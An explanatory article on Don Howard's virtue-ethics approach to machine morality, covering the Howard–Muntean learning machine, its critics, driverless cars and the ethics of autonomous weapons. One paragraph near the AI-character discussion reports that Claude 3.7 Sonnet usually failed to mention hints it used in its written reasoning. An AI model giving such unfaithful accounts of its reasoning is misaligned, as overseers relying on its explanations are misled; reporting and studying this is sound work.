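# Don Howard on Virtue Ethics for Autonomous Machines and Military Robots

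## Who is Don Howard, and why would a philosopher choose virtue ethics for machines?

Don Howard is a professor of philosophy at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana. Most of his scholarship is about the history and philosophy of modern physics, especially Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr. Since the early 2010s he has also written about robots, driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision.

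Howard's main proposal is that engineers should give rules to machines that make serious moral choices, and also let them learn good dispositions from cases, roughly as children do. It draws on virtue ethics, a family of moral theories that focus first on character and stable dispositions, and then on single acts or outcomes. Howard and the philosopher Ioan Muntean have designed a learning machine of this kind, and Howard has also drawn on virtue ethics to defend autonomous weapons.

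### From quantum physics to robots

Howard earned his first degree in physical science at Michigan State University in 1971, studied graduate physics there for a year, and then moved to philosophy at Boston University. He finished his doctorate in 1979 under Abner Shimony, a philosopher of physics. According to Howard's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), his dissertation was about Bohr and scientific realism, the question of whether physical theories describe the world as it is. He later helped edit Einstein's collected papers and in 1990 co-founded a society for the history of the philosophy of science.

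None of this suggests an interest in robots, which Howard seems to have developed through teaching. The University of Notre Dame's profile, *Don Howard*, mentions courses on the moral choices of atomic scientists during the Second World War and the Cold War, and on new weapons technologies and robot ethics. The syllabus for Howard's course *Robot Ethics* (2013) devoted most of the first month to *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who also visited the class. Students read Arkin's case for ethical autonomous weapons in the same week as Human Rights Watch's case against "killer robots". Howard told Saldana, in *Don Howard on Robot Ethics*, that Arkin's book had changed his thinking about the morality of such weapons.

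From July 2011 to June 2014, Howard directed Notre Dame's John J. Reilly Center for Science, Technology, and Values, which dates from 1985. The center ran a doctoral program in the history and philosophy of science, a joint degree in engineering and the liberal arts, and an undergraduate minor with 120 students. Howard said in the University of Notre Dame's *Seeking answers to complex questions* that the center's foremost research project, "informally called weapons ethics", concerned national security technologies. It covered drones, the biological enhancement of soldiers, cyber conflict and autonomous systems. From 2013 the center also hosted the annual meetings of the International Society for Military Ethics.

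The center reached a wider public with a yearly list of emerging ethical dilemmas in science and technology. It announced the first on December 17 in *Notre Dame's Reilly Center highlights emerging ethical dilemmas in science and technology* (2012). Fellows of the center and other experts helped to draw it up, so the entries should not be read as Howard's own words, but two of them closely match his later subjects. One concerned shared driverless cars, when three American states had legalized Google's driverless cars. The other, on autonomous systems "both for peaceful purposes and for war fighting", concerned whether scientists have a responsibility to design robots that could reduce human deaths. The University of Notre Dame published the second list on December 9 as *Notre Dame's Reilly Center releases list of emerging ethical dilemmas* (2013). It included an entry on automated law enforcement,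 according to which police robots never tire but cannot take in the context of a situation.

The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty took over as director of the Reilly Center on July 1, 2014. The center included robot swarms on its 2015 list of emerging ethical dilemmas, and the University of Notre Dame's *Reilly Center releases 2017 list of emerging ethical dilemmas and policy issues* added swarm warfare. Howard went back to teaching and writing. Notre Dame News' expert page, *Don Howard*, lists him as professor of philosophy, with artificial intelligence and robots' rights among his fields. The newest work on AI in his curriculum vitae, which runs to February 2024, is a paper with five co-authors on the ethics of AI in military planning and operations.

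### Can a machine be moral at all?

Anyone who picks a moral theory for machines has to believe that machines can behave morally in some useful sense. Howard's case for this draws as much on the history of science as on ethics. In *Can Machines Become Moral?*, an essay published by Big Questions Online in October 2016, he calls the limits of artificial intelligence "always an empirical question". His cautionary example is Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who declared in the 1830s that science could never discover what the sun is made of. Physicists were then developing the technique that gave the answer, the analysis of light by its spectrum.

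The best-known argument on the other side is John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses rule books to answer written questions in Chinese so well that native speakers suspect nothing. The person understands none of it, and Searle concludes that a computer would not either. Howard replies that we understand human consciousness too poorly to rule out that it simply is this sort of competence. He adds that neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of their internal connections, do not work from a rule book. A reader of the essay objected that Searle never claimed to explain consciousness, only to show that matching responses to stimuli does not produce it. Howard's appeal to our ignorance about consciousness does not answer this fair objection.

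Howard's proposal does not require machines to be conscious, though. He told another reader, a computer scientist, that he mainly meant "artificial systems that can learn to function in ethically appropriate ways". Talk of holding the machine itself responsible would have to wait for a "far distant day". An artificial moral agent in this modest sense sorts actions into right and wrong and acts on the result, and Searle's argument does not rule out such a machine.

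### One bath, three theories

Howard gives the example of a robot that helps his ninety-year-old mother into the bathtub. It must balance its duty to protect her with respect for her privacy and bodily integrity. Suppose she waves the robot away one morning when the floor is wet.

Rule-based ethics, which philosophers call deontology and associate with Immanuel Kant, requires acting on the duty that applies. Two duties apply here, never to handle a person without consent and never to leave a patient in danger of falling, and the robot cannot obey both. Its programmer needs a further rule to rank them, and then exceptions to that rule for patients who are confused or who always say no at first.

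A robot that followed consequentialist ethics, whose best-known form is utilitarianism, would estimate the chance of a fall, the harm of a broken hip and the distress of unwanted handling, then choose the action with the best expected outcome. To do this, it would need a common scale for physical injury and distress.

A virtue ethicist starts from the carer and asks what a kind, patient and respectful nurse would do. She might wait a minute, hold out an arm, look away and stay within reach. She has learned to do this by bathing many people, making mistakes and watching better nurses, rather than by deducing it from a principle. Howard describes virtues as "settled habits or dispositions to act" that a lifetime of moral learning shapes. He takes the idea from Aristotle and from Alasdair MacIntyre, the Notre Dame philosopher who wrote *After Virtue* (1981). The nurse still knows the rules on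 consent and fears a fall, but she has learned how much weight to give each in a particular situation.

Human virtue ethics usually rests on flourishing. One reason to be brave or generous is that these traits are part of a good life. Love of All Wisdom's *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's AI model Claude, favors virtues over rules for machines but points out that an entity without consciousness has no well-being to promote. A robot's virtues therefore need a justification other than flourishing.

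Howard's writing on robots' rights suggests a possible answer. Howard (2018), in *The time to debate whether robots should have rights is now*, proposes talking about civic virtues instead of rights. Civic virtues are the habits that help everyone in a community to live well, and he borrows a starting list from the political theorist Michael Walzer: loyalty, service, civility, tolerance and participation. On this view, a robot's civility could matter because of what it does for the people around it, whether or not the robot has a good of its own. However, Howard was writing about the conscious robots of the future, and he does not extend the answer to today's machines.

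The same article is hard to reconcile with the bathtub example. In it, Howard doubts that humans fundamentally have rights at all, and quotes MacIntyre's comparison of belief in rights to belief in witches and unicorns. Two years earlier, he had wanted the care robot to respect "a human being's rights to privacy and bodily integrity". He could say that governments confer these rights and that a robot should honor them for that reason. But then his mother's protection would depend on where she lives, which is what he complains of in 2018. To avoid this, he would have to base her protection on the virtue of respect alone.

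### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Howard takes his vocabulary for how engineers might build ethical machines from *Moral Machines* (2009), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen. In Howard's summary, they argue that artificial systems increasingly make decisions too fast for a person to step in, so engineers must build at least some ethical monitoring into the machines themselves.

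In top-down design, programmers encode a set of moral rules and add a routine that calculates costs and benefits. Howard's main example is Arkin's plan for military robots, which takes its rules from the law of armed conflict and from the rules of engagement for a particular mission or theater. Both of virtue ethics' rivals fit this approach, since a programmer can write down a duty or a formula for adding up benefits. Hicks (2014), whose academic advisor was Howard, likewise groups Kantian duty, utilitarianism and human rights as "principle-based" ethics in *Virtue Ethics for Robots* and sets virtue ethics against all of them.

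Bottom-up design lets the machine learn moral behavior from cases. Howard has in mind neural networks together with genetic algorithms, which produce many variants of a program, keep the better ones and repeat. Virtue ethics suits this approach because a trained network resembles a set of acquired dispositions more than a list of commands. According to the page for Spark Dialog's *The Robotic Moral Code*, a 2017 podcast with Howard, rules are easier to implement but cannot cover every dilemma, while learning is powerful and unpredictable.

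A hybrid design combines the two. The bath robot might have fixed rules limiting the force its arms can apply and requiring it to call for help after a fall, and within those rules it might learn when to offer an arm. Howard expects future work to go this way. He says the objections to top-down design show that it is insufficient, not invalid.

### Why rules run out

Howard objects that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that calculating consequences becomes intractable in all but the simplest cases.

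The wet bathroom floor illustrates the first. Each exception leads to another, and even with a perfect rule about the "danger of falling", the robot must still judge whether this floor is dangerous today. The catch-all that a defender of rules might add, to stop and call a human when in doubt, covers every contingency only on paper. Stopping is also a choice, and possibly the worst one available when the robot is holding a wet patient halfway out of the tub. In a fast-moving situation, nobody may have time to answer the call.

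Howard illustrates the second objection with the question of whether to weigh the interests of all future generations as heavily as those of people living now. This is an odd choice, because the difficulty is deciding what to add up, which more computing power would not settle. His objection needs only the ordinary difficulty that an action has effects too far-reaching for any machine to trace, many of which are unforeseeable.

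Anthropic has given much the same reason for cultivating judgment in Claude. Love of All Wisdom quotes Anthropic's wish that the model find the best action in "situations that such rules might fail to anticipate". Kuipers (2018) likewise lists urgency, the world's unbounded complexity and the need to learn among the demands on a moral robot, but concludes that none of the three theories, including virtue ethics, can meet them all alone.

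That caution is right, because a machine that learns will still meet unforeseen cases. Its training examples are finite, just as a programmer's rules are. Learning gives it a different way to handle a new case, by similarity to cases it has seen. Neural networks are good at detecting similarity, but each system has to be tested to see whether the similarities it detects are the morally important ones. The argument also supports learning more directly than it supports virtue. To get from learning to virtue, Howard needs the further premise that moral competence consists mostly of habit.

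Some critics call a trained network a black box and demand that a moral machine reconstruct the steps behind each decision. Howard replies that people cannot do this either. He says they mostly act from habit and make up their reasons afterwards, and no one can be sure what another person will decide. This answers anyone who holds machines to a standard that humans fail, but it is less convincing as reassurance about machines. We have long experience of how human character goes wrong, and we can blame and punish one another, whereas Howard himself says a machine is not yet the kind of thing that can be held responsible.

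He even welcomes some of the unpredictability. He told a reader that networks trained this way will vary, and that variation within limits should be a design objective because we prize moral diversity among people. A hospital might object if two of its ten care robots treated the same refusal in opposite ways.

Howard also observes in the 2018 article that robots can do their moral learning in simulation, far more quickly than children. Kuipers adds that engineers may be able to copy the results into new robots. Copying would spread a bad habit to every bathroom where the robots work, whereas a nurse's bad habit harms only her own patients. This is a practical reason to keep some fixed rules that constrain what the robots have learned.

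## How would Howard and Muntean's machine learn to be good?

Howard and Muntean's artificial moral agent would learn right and wrong from examples of human conduct, and a process modeled on natural selection would then improve it. They worked out the design in three papers between 2014 and 2017 and tried part of it on a problem about a crowded lifeboat. They did not publish a complete working version.

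### Three papers and four hypotheses

In their 2014 paper, Howard and Muntean proposed "virtual virtue ethics", a version of human virtue ethics adapted to artificial agents. They had not yet built the machine, but they planned to use a genetic algorithm in which possible moral actions would compete with one another. Engineers could put rules into the first generation or use them to correct the results, but the machine would not decide simply by following rules or calculating the best outcome.

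Howard and Muntean scaled back their plan in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, presented at a symposium at Stanford University in 2016. The AAMA would study data on how people typically behave, learn to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, and then predict behavior consistent with those examples in new situations. They now used neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by variation and selection over many generations. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean (2017) defended the design's philosophical basis more fully and offered to share their code and data on request.

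Howard and Muntean base the design on four hypotheses. The computational hypothesis is that a computer can model moral cognition. The agent-centered hypothesis is that designers should start from an agent's lasting dispositions instead of from rules for single actions. The case-based hypothesis is that it is better to learn from particular cases than to apply general principles. The fourth hypothesis is that "soft computing", here a combination of neural networks and evolutionary methods, suits the job better than conventional programming.

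The case-based hypothesis reflects moral particularism, the view that moral judgment works case by case and does not depend on exceptionless principles. Some of the evidence for it came from the philosopher Marcello Guarini, who in 2006 trained neural networks on cases in which one person killed another in various circumstances. The networks then judged new cases without any exceptionless principle. But as Howard and Muntean acknowledge in a note to *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Guarini concluded that the networks still needed "contributory" principles, on which a feature counts for or against an action without being decisive. His results therefore support only a moderate particularism. They also show that a program can learn from cases without having anything like a character, so someone could accept the case-based hypothesis and reject the agent-centered one.

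### What counts as a moral agent

Howard and Muntean defend moral functionalism, the view that whether something is a moral agent depends on what it can do, not what it is made of. This is their answer to the many philosophers who hold that a machine cannot be a moral agent because it lacks consciousness, free will or real understanding. Howard and Muntean point out that we already count companies and military chains of command as moral agents, and they quote John Rawls's remark that the "persons" in his theory of justice can include nations, business firms and churches. If a firm can act unjustly without a brain of its own, perhaps a machine can too. A critic could reply that a firm is made up of people who have brains.

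Functionalism comes in several kinds. Peter Danielson counts as moral any rational agent that restrains itself when others cooperate. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit define moral terms by the role they play in everyday moral thinking. They add that two situations alike in every descriptive respect must also be alike morally. Howard and Muntean draw on Jackson and Pettit but give the central role to dispositions, which they think a machine can acquire much as people learn a practical skill.

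Jackson and Pettit's condition matters in practice to engineers because a program that turns descriptions into verdicts gives the same verdict whenever the description is the same. If two cases look identical in the data but people judge them differently, either the description is missing something or the people have been inconsistent.

Under functionalism, the dispute is about which abilities a moral agent needs. A critic can insist that a moral agent must be able to feel remorse or answer for what it has done, and the AAMA can do neither. Semler (2025) gives Howard and Muntean some support by arguing that moral agency does not require consciousness. Gudmunsen (2025), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, thinks existing machines are not normally both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, but he considers evolution the most promising way to make machines that are.

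Functionalism also does not favor virtue ethics over its rivals. Howard and Muntean note that it fits rule-based, utilitarian and rights-based theories equally well, so their case for virtue ethics has to come from the other hypotheses.

### Learning from a lifeboat

In 1974 the ecologist Garrett Hardin compared rich countries to lifeboats with little room to spare. Howard and Muntean turned the image into cases for a machine to learn from. Each case describes the facts (how many seats the boat has, how many people are aboard and how many are in the water), the driver's action, its physical consequences and the driver's intentions. The action is +m if the driver takes m people out of the water, 0 if the driver does nothing, and −n if the driver puts n people overboard. The machine has to learn a function:

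f(facts, action, consequences, intentions) = right, wrong or neutral

In an illustration with invented numbers and labels, a boat has 10 seats and 8 people aboard, and 5 more people are in the water.

| Action | Physical consequence | Driver | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 10 aboard, boat afloat, 3 in the water | honest | right |
| +2 | 10 aboard, boat afloat, 3 in the water | bribed | wrong |
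| 0 | 8 aboard, boat afloat, 5 in the water | honest | wrong |
| +5 | 13 aboard, boat sinks | honest | wrong |
| −1 | 7 aboard, boat afloat, 6 in the water | honest | wrong |

The top two rows differ only in the driver's intentions, so without that column no function could fit both labels. If the boat were already full, a person labeling the cases might label doing nothing as neutral. Before learning starts, a few simple rules can exclude impossible combinations, such as taking 6 people out of the water when only 5 are there.

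Some of these labels are debatable, but someone has to choose them, and the machine will learn that person's judgment. For example, a driver who sinks the boat by trying to save everyone has made a terrible mistake, but a virtue ethicist might hesitate to call the attempt wrong.

The neural network receives each case as a row of numbers. The second row of the table might become 10, 8, 5, +2, 1, 1, where the last two numbers mean that the boat floats and that the driver took a bribe. The network multiplies these numbers by its connection strengths, passes the results through one or more hidden layers, and produces a verdict. The training program compares the verdict with the label, adjusts the connections to reduce the error, and cycles through all the cases many times. Engineers call this supervised learning. If training goes well, the network will also give sensible verdicts on boats that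 weren't in its training cases, such as one with 14 seats and 11 people aboard.

Evolution then works on a population of networks that differ in their connection strengths, how they learn and how many layers they have. The program scores each network, discards the worst, and recombines and mutates the rest. Designers can also reward simplicity or speed. Howard and Muntean briefly consider extending the model to NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's method for evolving a network's structure along with its connection strengths.

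### The trouble with case 14

In slides from 2015, Howard and Muntean reported a test in which the best networks all missed the same case, number 14, which Howard and Muntean then relabeled. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke 2022) describes their experiment as one in which networks learn to identify anomalies in moral data. On that reading, the networks had found a human error.

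Whoever labeled the cases may have made a mistake. Anyone who labels cases by hand will sometimes make mistakes, and people do revise a moral judgment when it clashes with their other judgments. If a dozen cases of bribed drivers are labeled "wrong" and one is labeled "right" for no visible reason, the odd label is probably a mistake.

However, the agreement among the networks is weak evidence for this. If they all learned from the same cases, described by the same few inputs, they could easily all make the same mistake. The inputs may have left out whatever made case 14 special, and then every network would miss it. Particularists have a further reason to be careful, because they expect some cases to break the pattern that the others suggest, and relabeling every such case to fit would leave no exceptions in the data.

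Howard and Muntean could have checked by having people who had not seen the networks' verdicts label case 14 afresh, or by training new networks on fuller descriptions. Without such a check, we would learn very little from a better score after the relabeling.

The test also did not examine Howard and Muntean's main idea, the "robo-virtue". This is their term for the machine counterpart of a virtue, a stable disposition to judge well across many cases that a network acquires through training and selection. They hoped that evolution would produce "a minimal and optimal set of virtues", but they never measured any. Correct verdicts about lifeboats do not amount to honesty. To test for honesty, they would have had to check whether a network that condemned the bribed driver also condemned a bribed judge, and whether a robot under its control refused bribes itself. In the model, the driver's intentions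 are only data and correspond to nothing inside the machine. The AAMA judges drivers but never steers the boat, and Howard himself describes a virtue as a disposition to act.

### Objections and replies

Arkin is one of the critics who call a trained network a black box. He thinks a moral machine must at least be able to justify its choices, and he objects that an operator cannot reliably predict what a trained network will do. In his 2023 article *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, Howard repeats his reply that people are no different. He adds that researchers are successfully working on ways to extract rules from networks and explain their outputs.

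These two replies are in tension. A rationalization only has to sound reasonable, but an investigator asking why a care robot left a patient on the floor needs the actual cause, and a robot that was good at rationalizing would make that cause harder to find. Rule extraction is the more useful reply, provided the extracted rules describe what the network does.

Another objection is that people do not agree on which morality to teach. Howard again appeals to the value of moral diversity, this time because people learn from one another's differences. Health-care robots in Saudi Arabia, for instance, might rightly have different habits from North American ones about touching patients and seeing unveiled bodies. For weapons, he answers instead that states already agree on the law of war, and that both Saudi Arabia and the United States have ratified the main principles of the Geneva Conventions.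 This is a good answer for the written law, but it does not settle how to label a hard case under that law, and a learning machine needs labels. The health-care answer also assumes that each robot serves one community, but a hospital in Ohio may have Saudi patients.

Ryan Tonkens uses virtue ethics itself to object to the project. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) reports his argument that it would be unjust to create an autonomous moral agent and then force tasks on it, so a virtuous engineer would not build one. Tonkens had earlier made a similar challenge based on Kantian ethics. White's *Autonomous Reboot* describes that challenge as a demand for machines that are rational and free yet perfectly ethical.

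The AAMA escapes Tonkens's charge of injustice if "autonomous" means only that it works without a person controlling each step. Stenseke's example is a helicopter that can fly itself but did not choose its goal and cannot refuse it. Nobody wrongs such a helicopter by sending it somewhere. But this reply makes the AAMA a much less impressive moral agent, since a person of good character can refuse an order. Other Aristotelians, Redín and Sison (2023), are cautious for a different reason. They argue that the existence of artificial moral agents creates no obligation to use them or develop them further, and they compare them to landmines and nuclear arsenals.

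In *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, Boyles (2024) applies David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Boyles argues that machines that learn from their surroundings collect only facts, so their apparent moral judgments have no proper grounding, however sensible they look.

Howard and Muntean could answer that their data include more than bare facts, because a person has already labeled each case right, wrong or neutral. The machine only has to extend these human judgments to new cases. Boyles has also made his argument against machines with programmed principles, so it gives no reason to prefer rules to learning. It is harder to answer his second point, that a machine that absorbs the customs around it learns what people do, while ethics is about what they should do. The 2016 paper refers to data on the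 typical behavior of humans, and typical drivers might well take the bribe. A virtue ethicist would want the machine to learn from good people, so someone must first identify them.

### What others built

Stenseke, who works at Lund University in Sweden, adopted Howard and Muntean's moral functionalism and their idea of virtues as learned dispositions. His 2021 paper cites a survey of more than 50 attempts to implement ethics in machines, none of which focused mainly on virtue ethics. He wrote that only a handful of published articles dealt with constructing artificial virtuous agents, and that none gave implementation details.

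A year later he criticized Howard and Muntean's design directly. If evolution may change a network's connections, learning method and structure all at once, the search has infinitely many dimensions. Because they define fitness ambiguously, even unlimited computing power would not guarantee a morally excellent machine. The second criticism is more serious, since faster computers don't help if the search is for the wrong thing.

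Stenseke's own agents live in a simulation called BridgeWorld. Every day they cross from a central island to one of four others to look for food, which grows on only one of them at a time. An agent may fall off a bridge, and whoever tries to rescue it may drown too. Agents can also beg for food or ask others where it is, and the others may lie. Each agent has three virtues, courage, generosity and honesty, which Stenseke represents as numbers from −1 to +1. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice at −1 and recklessness at +1. When an action brings an agent closer to the goal Stenseke set, such as more praise and less blame from the others, the program reinforces the virtue that led to the action.

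The agents learned to handle these problems of cooperation. Unlike the AAMA, they had to act and were affected by the results, which is closer to what Aristotle meant by learning virtue. But Stenseke chose the three virtues and the goal by hand, so the experiment does not show that a machine could discover for itself which dispositions are good.

A more recent experiment shows how much the choice of goal matters. *The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) used NEAT to evolve networks that played a text adventure game. The language model GPT-4o generated each scenario with four possible actions, determined which of them the player would survive, and rated how ethical each one was. The agent played 500 scenarios at each of three danger levels (2, 5 and 8 out of 10), with 25 generations of evolution after each batch. Fitness depended on how accurately a network predicted survival,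 not on the ethics ratings.

At the lowest danger level, the choices that led to survival had an average ethics score of 0.78 out of 1, against 0.65 for those that led to death. At the highest level this reversed, to 0.63 for survival and 0.79 for death. Yet the fitness of the evolved networks had almost no correlation with their ethics scores in any round (−0.026, 0.026 and 0.031, none statistically significant). In a final test of 300 scenarios, GPT-4o itself and a network trained by a different method both chose less ethically as the danger rose. Waldner and Miikkulainen report the same trend for the NEAT agent, but it was not statistically significant.

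Waldner and Miikkulainen's experiment did not test Howard and Muntean's machine, whose networks would earn fitness for correct moral verdicts. The result still bears on the design, because selection did not improve a quality that the fitness score left out. If Howard and Muntean reward correct verdicts about lifeboats, they should expect networks that judge lifeboat cases well. They would need a separate argument that the networks would also become honest or kind.

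AI companies have since begun to train character into language models by other means. In a method that Anthropic described in 2024, its model Claude writes several replies to a message, ranks them by how well they fit a list of desired traits, and learns from the rankings. Such models can also give reasons for their answers in plain English, which seems to be what Arkin wanted. But when Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the times it used one. Howard could reply that people are no better, but anyone who relies on a machine's explanation to find out what went wrong could still often be misled.

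## Why does Howard defend driverless cars and autonomous weapons?

Howard judges driverless cars and autonomous weapons by the same test. All systems fail, he told Saldana, so we should ask whether these fail more or less often than people do. His favorite illustration is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice disabled a sensor, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots then stalled the plane. Howard thinks the aircraft would probably have done better if its designers had left out the switch to manual control. That is doubtful, because the autopilot switched off when it lost the reliable airspeed readings it needed to fly.

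The test is sensible, but it needs data. Road safety researchers can count injuries per mile for driverless cars and for human drivers on similar streets. Nobody has comparable figures for autonomous weapons, so Howard's case for those weapons relies much more on argument.

### Driverless cars

In *Robots on the Road* (2013), Howard called the fastest possible switch to driverless cars a moral imperative. Road accidents killed about 1.24 million people a year and injured 20 to 50 million more. He blamed mainly drivers, who may be drunk, tired, angry, distracted or badly trained. A computer is none of these, so he expected deaths and injuries to fall to nearly zero. He wrote that anyone who could speed up the change but delayed would have "blood on" their hands.

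Howard also argued that driverless cars would let blind people, amputees and the very old travel alone, although he conceded that many of the world's 39 million blind people have neither decent roads nor the money for a car. He argued that shared driverless cars would bring shops and restaurants back to city centers, since customers would no longer have to park. He expected South Bend, the city next to Notre Dame, to gain more than New York.

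Howard wrote that "all of the basic technical problems have been solved" and cited Volvo's promise to have fully autonomous cars in showrooms by 2018, a date Volvo missed. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona repeatedly misclassified Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, then hit and killed her. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. Engineers still had to teach the cars to cope with situations nobody had foreseen, which is the same difficulty Howard raises against rule-based ethics.

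Howard was closer to the truth about safety. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing Waymo's cars, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The researchers work for Waymo, and the mileage is too small to support strong conclusions about deaths, since American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles. Still, this is a large improvement on human driving, as Howard predicted.

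This safety record does not show that Howard was right to condemn delay. The cars of 2013 had no such record, and developers used some of the delay to make them safer. Saving a million lives a year also remains a distant goal, because about nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, most of which have no driverless service.

### Arkin's robot soldier

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (Howard, 2022) reviews the common arguments for a ban, describes the possible gains from autonomy, and proposes a way to regulate it. The 2023 adaptation, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, concentrates on the gains and the proposal. Howard published both during "Warring with Machines", a 2020–2023 project on virtue ethics and military AI at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

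Howard takes his main argument from Arkin. Human soldiers commit war crimes alarmingly often, so a robot only has to be better than the average soldier. It feels no hunger, fatigue or grief for a dead friend. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold fire in a doubtful case where a soldier might rightly shoot in self-defense.

Arkin's design adds a separate component that can veto attacks. When the robot's control system proposes an attack, this component checks it against stored rules from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It permits the attack only if no rule forbids it, the mission's orders call for it, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. If the robot cannot identify the target with enough confidence, it holds fire. A human operator can override the refusal, but the robot first warns that the attack may be a war crime.

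Howard calls this component the "ethical adaptor", but in Arkin's book it is the ethical governor. The adaptor acts after an attack. If the damage was worse than predicted, it raises a number that represents guilt, and as the number rises, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons. Howard's argument still holds despite the mix-up. But he does not discuss the actual adaptor, which is closer than the governor to his own idea of moral learning because it lets experience change how the robot behaves.

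The veto depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. A robot that classifies a farmer's shovel as a rifle with high confidence will not register any doubt. Howard also concedes that another army could build the same machine with "fire" as the default.

### What soldiers told the Army

The evidence about human soldiers comes mostly from MHAT IV, a survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team carried out in Iraq in 2006. Howard calls the results "staggering" but doesn't give the figures.

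| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Damaged or destroyed Iraqi property unnecessarily | 9% | 12% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |
| Faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

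These answers are disturbing, and the survey also linked mistreatment of civilians to anger and heavy combat, which fits Arkin's point about stress. But the answers do not show how often troops committed war crimes, because some troops will have hidden what they did and people do not always act on their attitudes. Someone who did not know how to respond in a hard situation may still know what a war crime is, so Howard goes too far when he speaks of ignorance about "what even constitutes a war crime". The survey also covered only one country's forces in one war.

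A bigger problem for Howard's comparison is that an armed drone could never commit many of the acts in the table, because it does not search houses or guard prisoners. The comparison should use how often soldiers wrongly attack people in situations where an army would send a machine instead. MHAT IV did not measure that, and there is no corresponding figure for robots.

### The hospital in Kunduz

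On October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Howard argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired. Its rules would have included the coordinates of hospitals, and it would have used its cameras to search for a red cross or red crescent, which is easy to recognize when painted large on a roof.

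The American military's inquiry partly supports this. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early and never received the list, partly because the aircraft's communications equipment failed. They were looking for a different building and mistook the hospital for it, working from a verbal description. Headquarters received the target's coordinates about a minute before the firing began, and nobody noticed that they belonged to the hospital.

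A computer with the list would have made that match instantly. A drone that took off without the list could not have made it, though its designers could have programmed it not to fire without the list. Howard's other safeguard would probably have failed, because the inquiry found no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily have seen at night.

The Kunduz case also points to an option that Howard leaves out. An air force could install the same check in an aircraft with a human crew, so that the guns lock when the target is on the list. Arkin's veto does not require the machine to choose its own targets. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous weapon and a soldier who has the same software, whereas Howard compares the weapon with a soldier who lacks it.

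Some of his other suggested gains do depend on autonomy. Armies could protect aid convoys with robot escorts, or intervene against genocide at less risk to their own troops. He also reports an engineering student's ironic answer to the worry that remote warfare dehumanizes drone operators: take the dehumanized human out of the loop. Howard doubts that operators are dehumanized. They may watch a target for hours and see his wife and children, and he thinks this helps to explain their "extremely high" reported rates of post-traumatic stress. But Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, whose study he cites, found significant symptoms in 4.3% of US Air Force drone operators, below the 10–18% usual among troops returning from deployment. And if operators come to know the people they watch, taking them out of the loop removes someone who might have objected to the strike.

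### Telling soldiers from civilians

Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have long objected that machines cannot meet the legal requirement of discrimination, which is to distinguish combatants and military targets from civilians and protected sites. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) quotes the campaign as saying that robots would lack human judgment and "the ability to understand context".

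Howard answers that only research can settle what machines are able to do, and that the difficulty depends on the task. His easy case is Brimstone, a British missile that can pick its own target after launch. The operator confines it to a designated area, where it only has to tell a tank from a passenger car. His hard case is a robot sentry at a checkpoint. When a car speeds toward the barrier, the driver may be a suicide bomber or a frightened father who has not understood the signs. The sentry would also have to recognize people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

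This is a good reply to anyone who says that no machine could ever discriminate. But Brimstone does well largely because a person has already made the difficult judgments, that the tanks in that area belong to the enemy and that no civilians are sheltering beside them. No one has made these judgments for the sentry, and it can't always safely hold fire, because its mistakes could kill the people behind the barrier. Howard's examples thus support autonomy for narrow tasks against military equipment, but they give little support for replacing infantry with robots among civilians, where the soldiers in MHAT IV were having trouble.

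### The Article 36 proposal

Howard wants autonomous weapons to be regulated, and he would build on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Since 1977, this article has required states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

First, a group of government experts at the United Nations would specify what a weapon must be able to do to comply with the law: how well it must discriminate for its intended use, how it should judge proportionality, and how it should recognize protected people and buildings. Developers would then have to show in realistic trials that their weapons meet these specifications. Howard does not expect developers to share their designs, but aircraft makers already put control systems through certification tests, and arms companies like to show off their products. Each state would certify its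 own weapons and, ideally, file the certificates with the United Nations or the Red Cross.

Howard acknowledges that legal reviews of weapons have weaknesses. Some reviews are perfunctory, and only a few states have confirmed that they carry them out regularly. A government can avoid a review by calling a weapon a modification of an existing one, as critics say the United States did when it gave the B61 nuclear bomb a steerable tail. Others object that reviewing weapons one at a time misses the larger change in who controls the use of force. Howard answers that public expectations can still pressure governments, as they did over land mines and cluster munitions.

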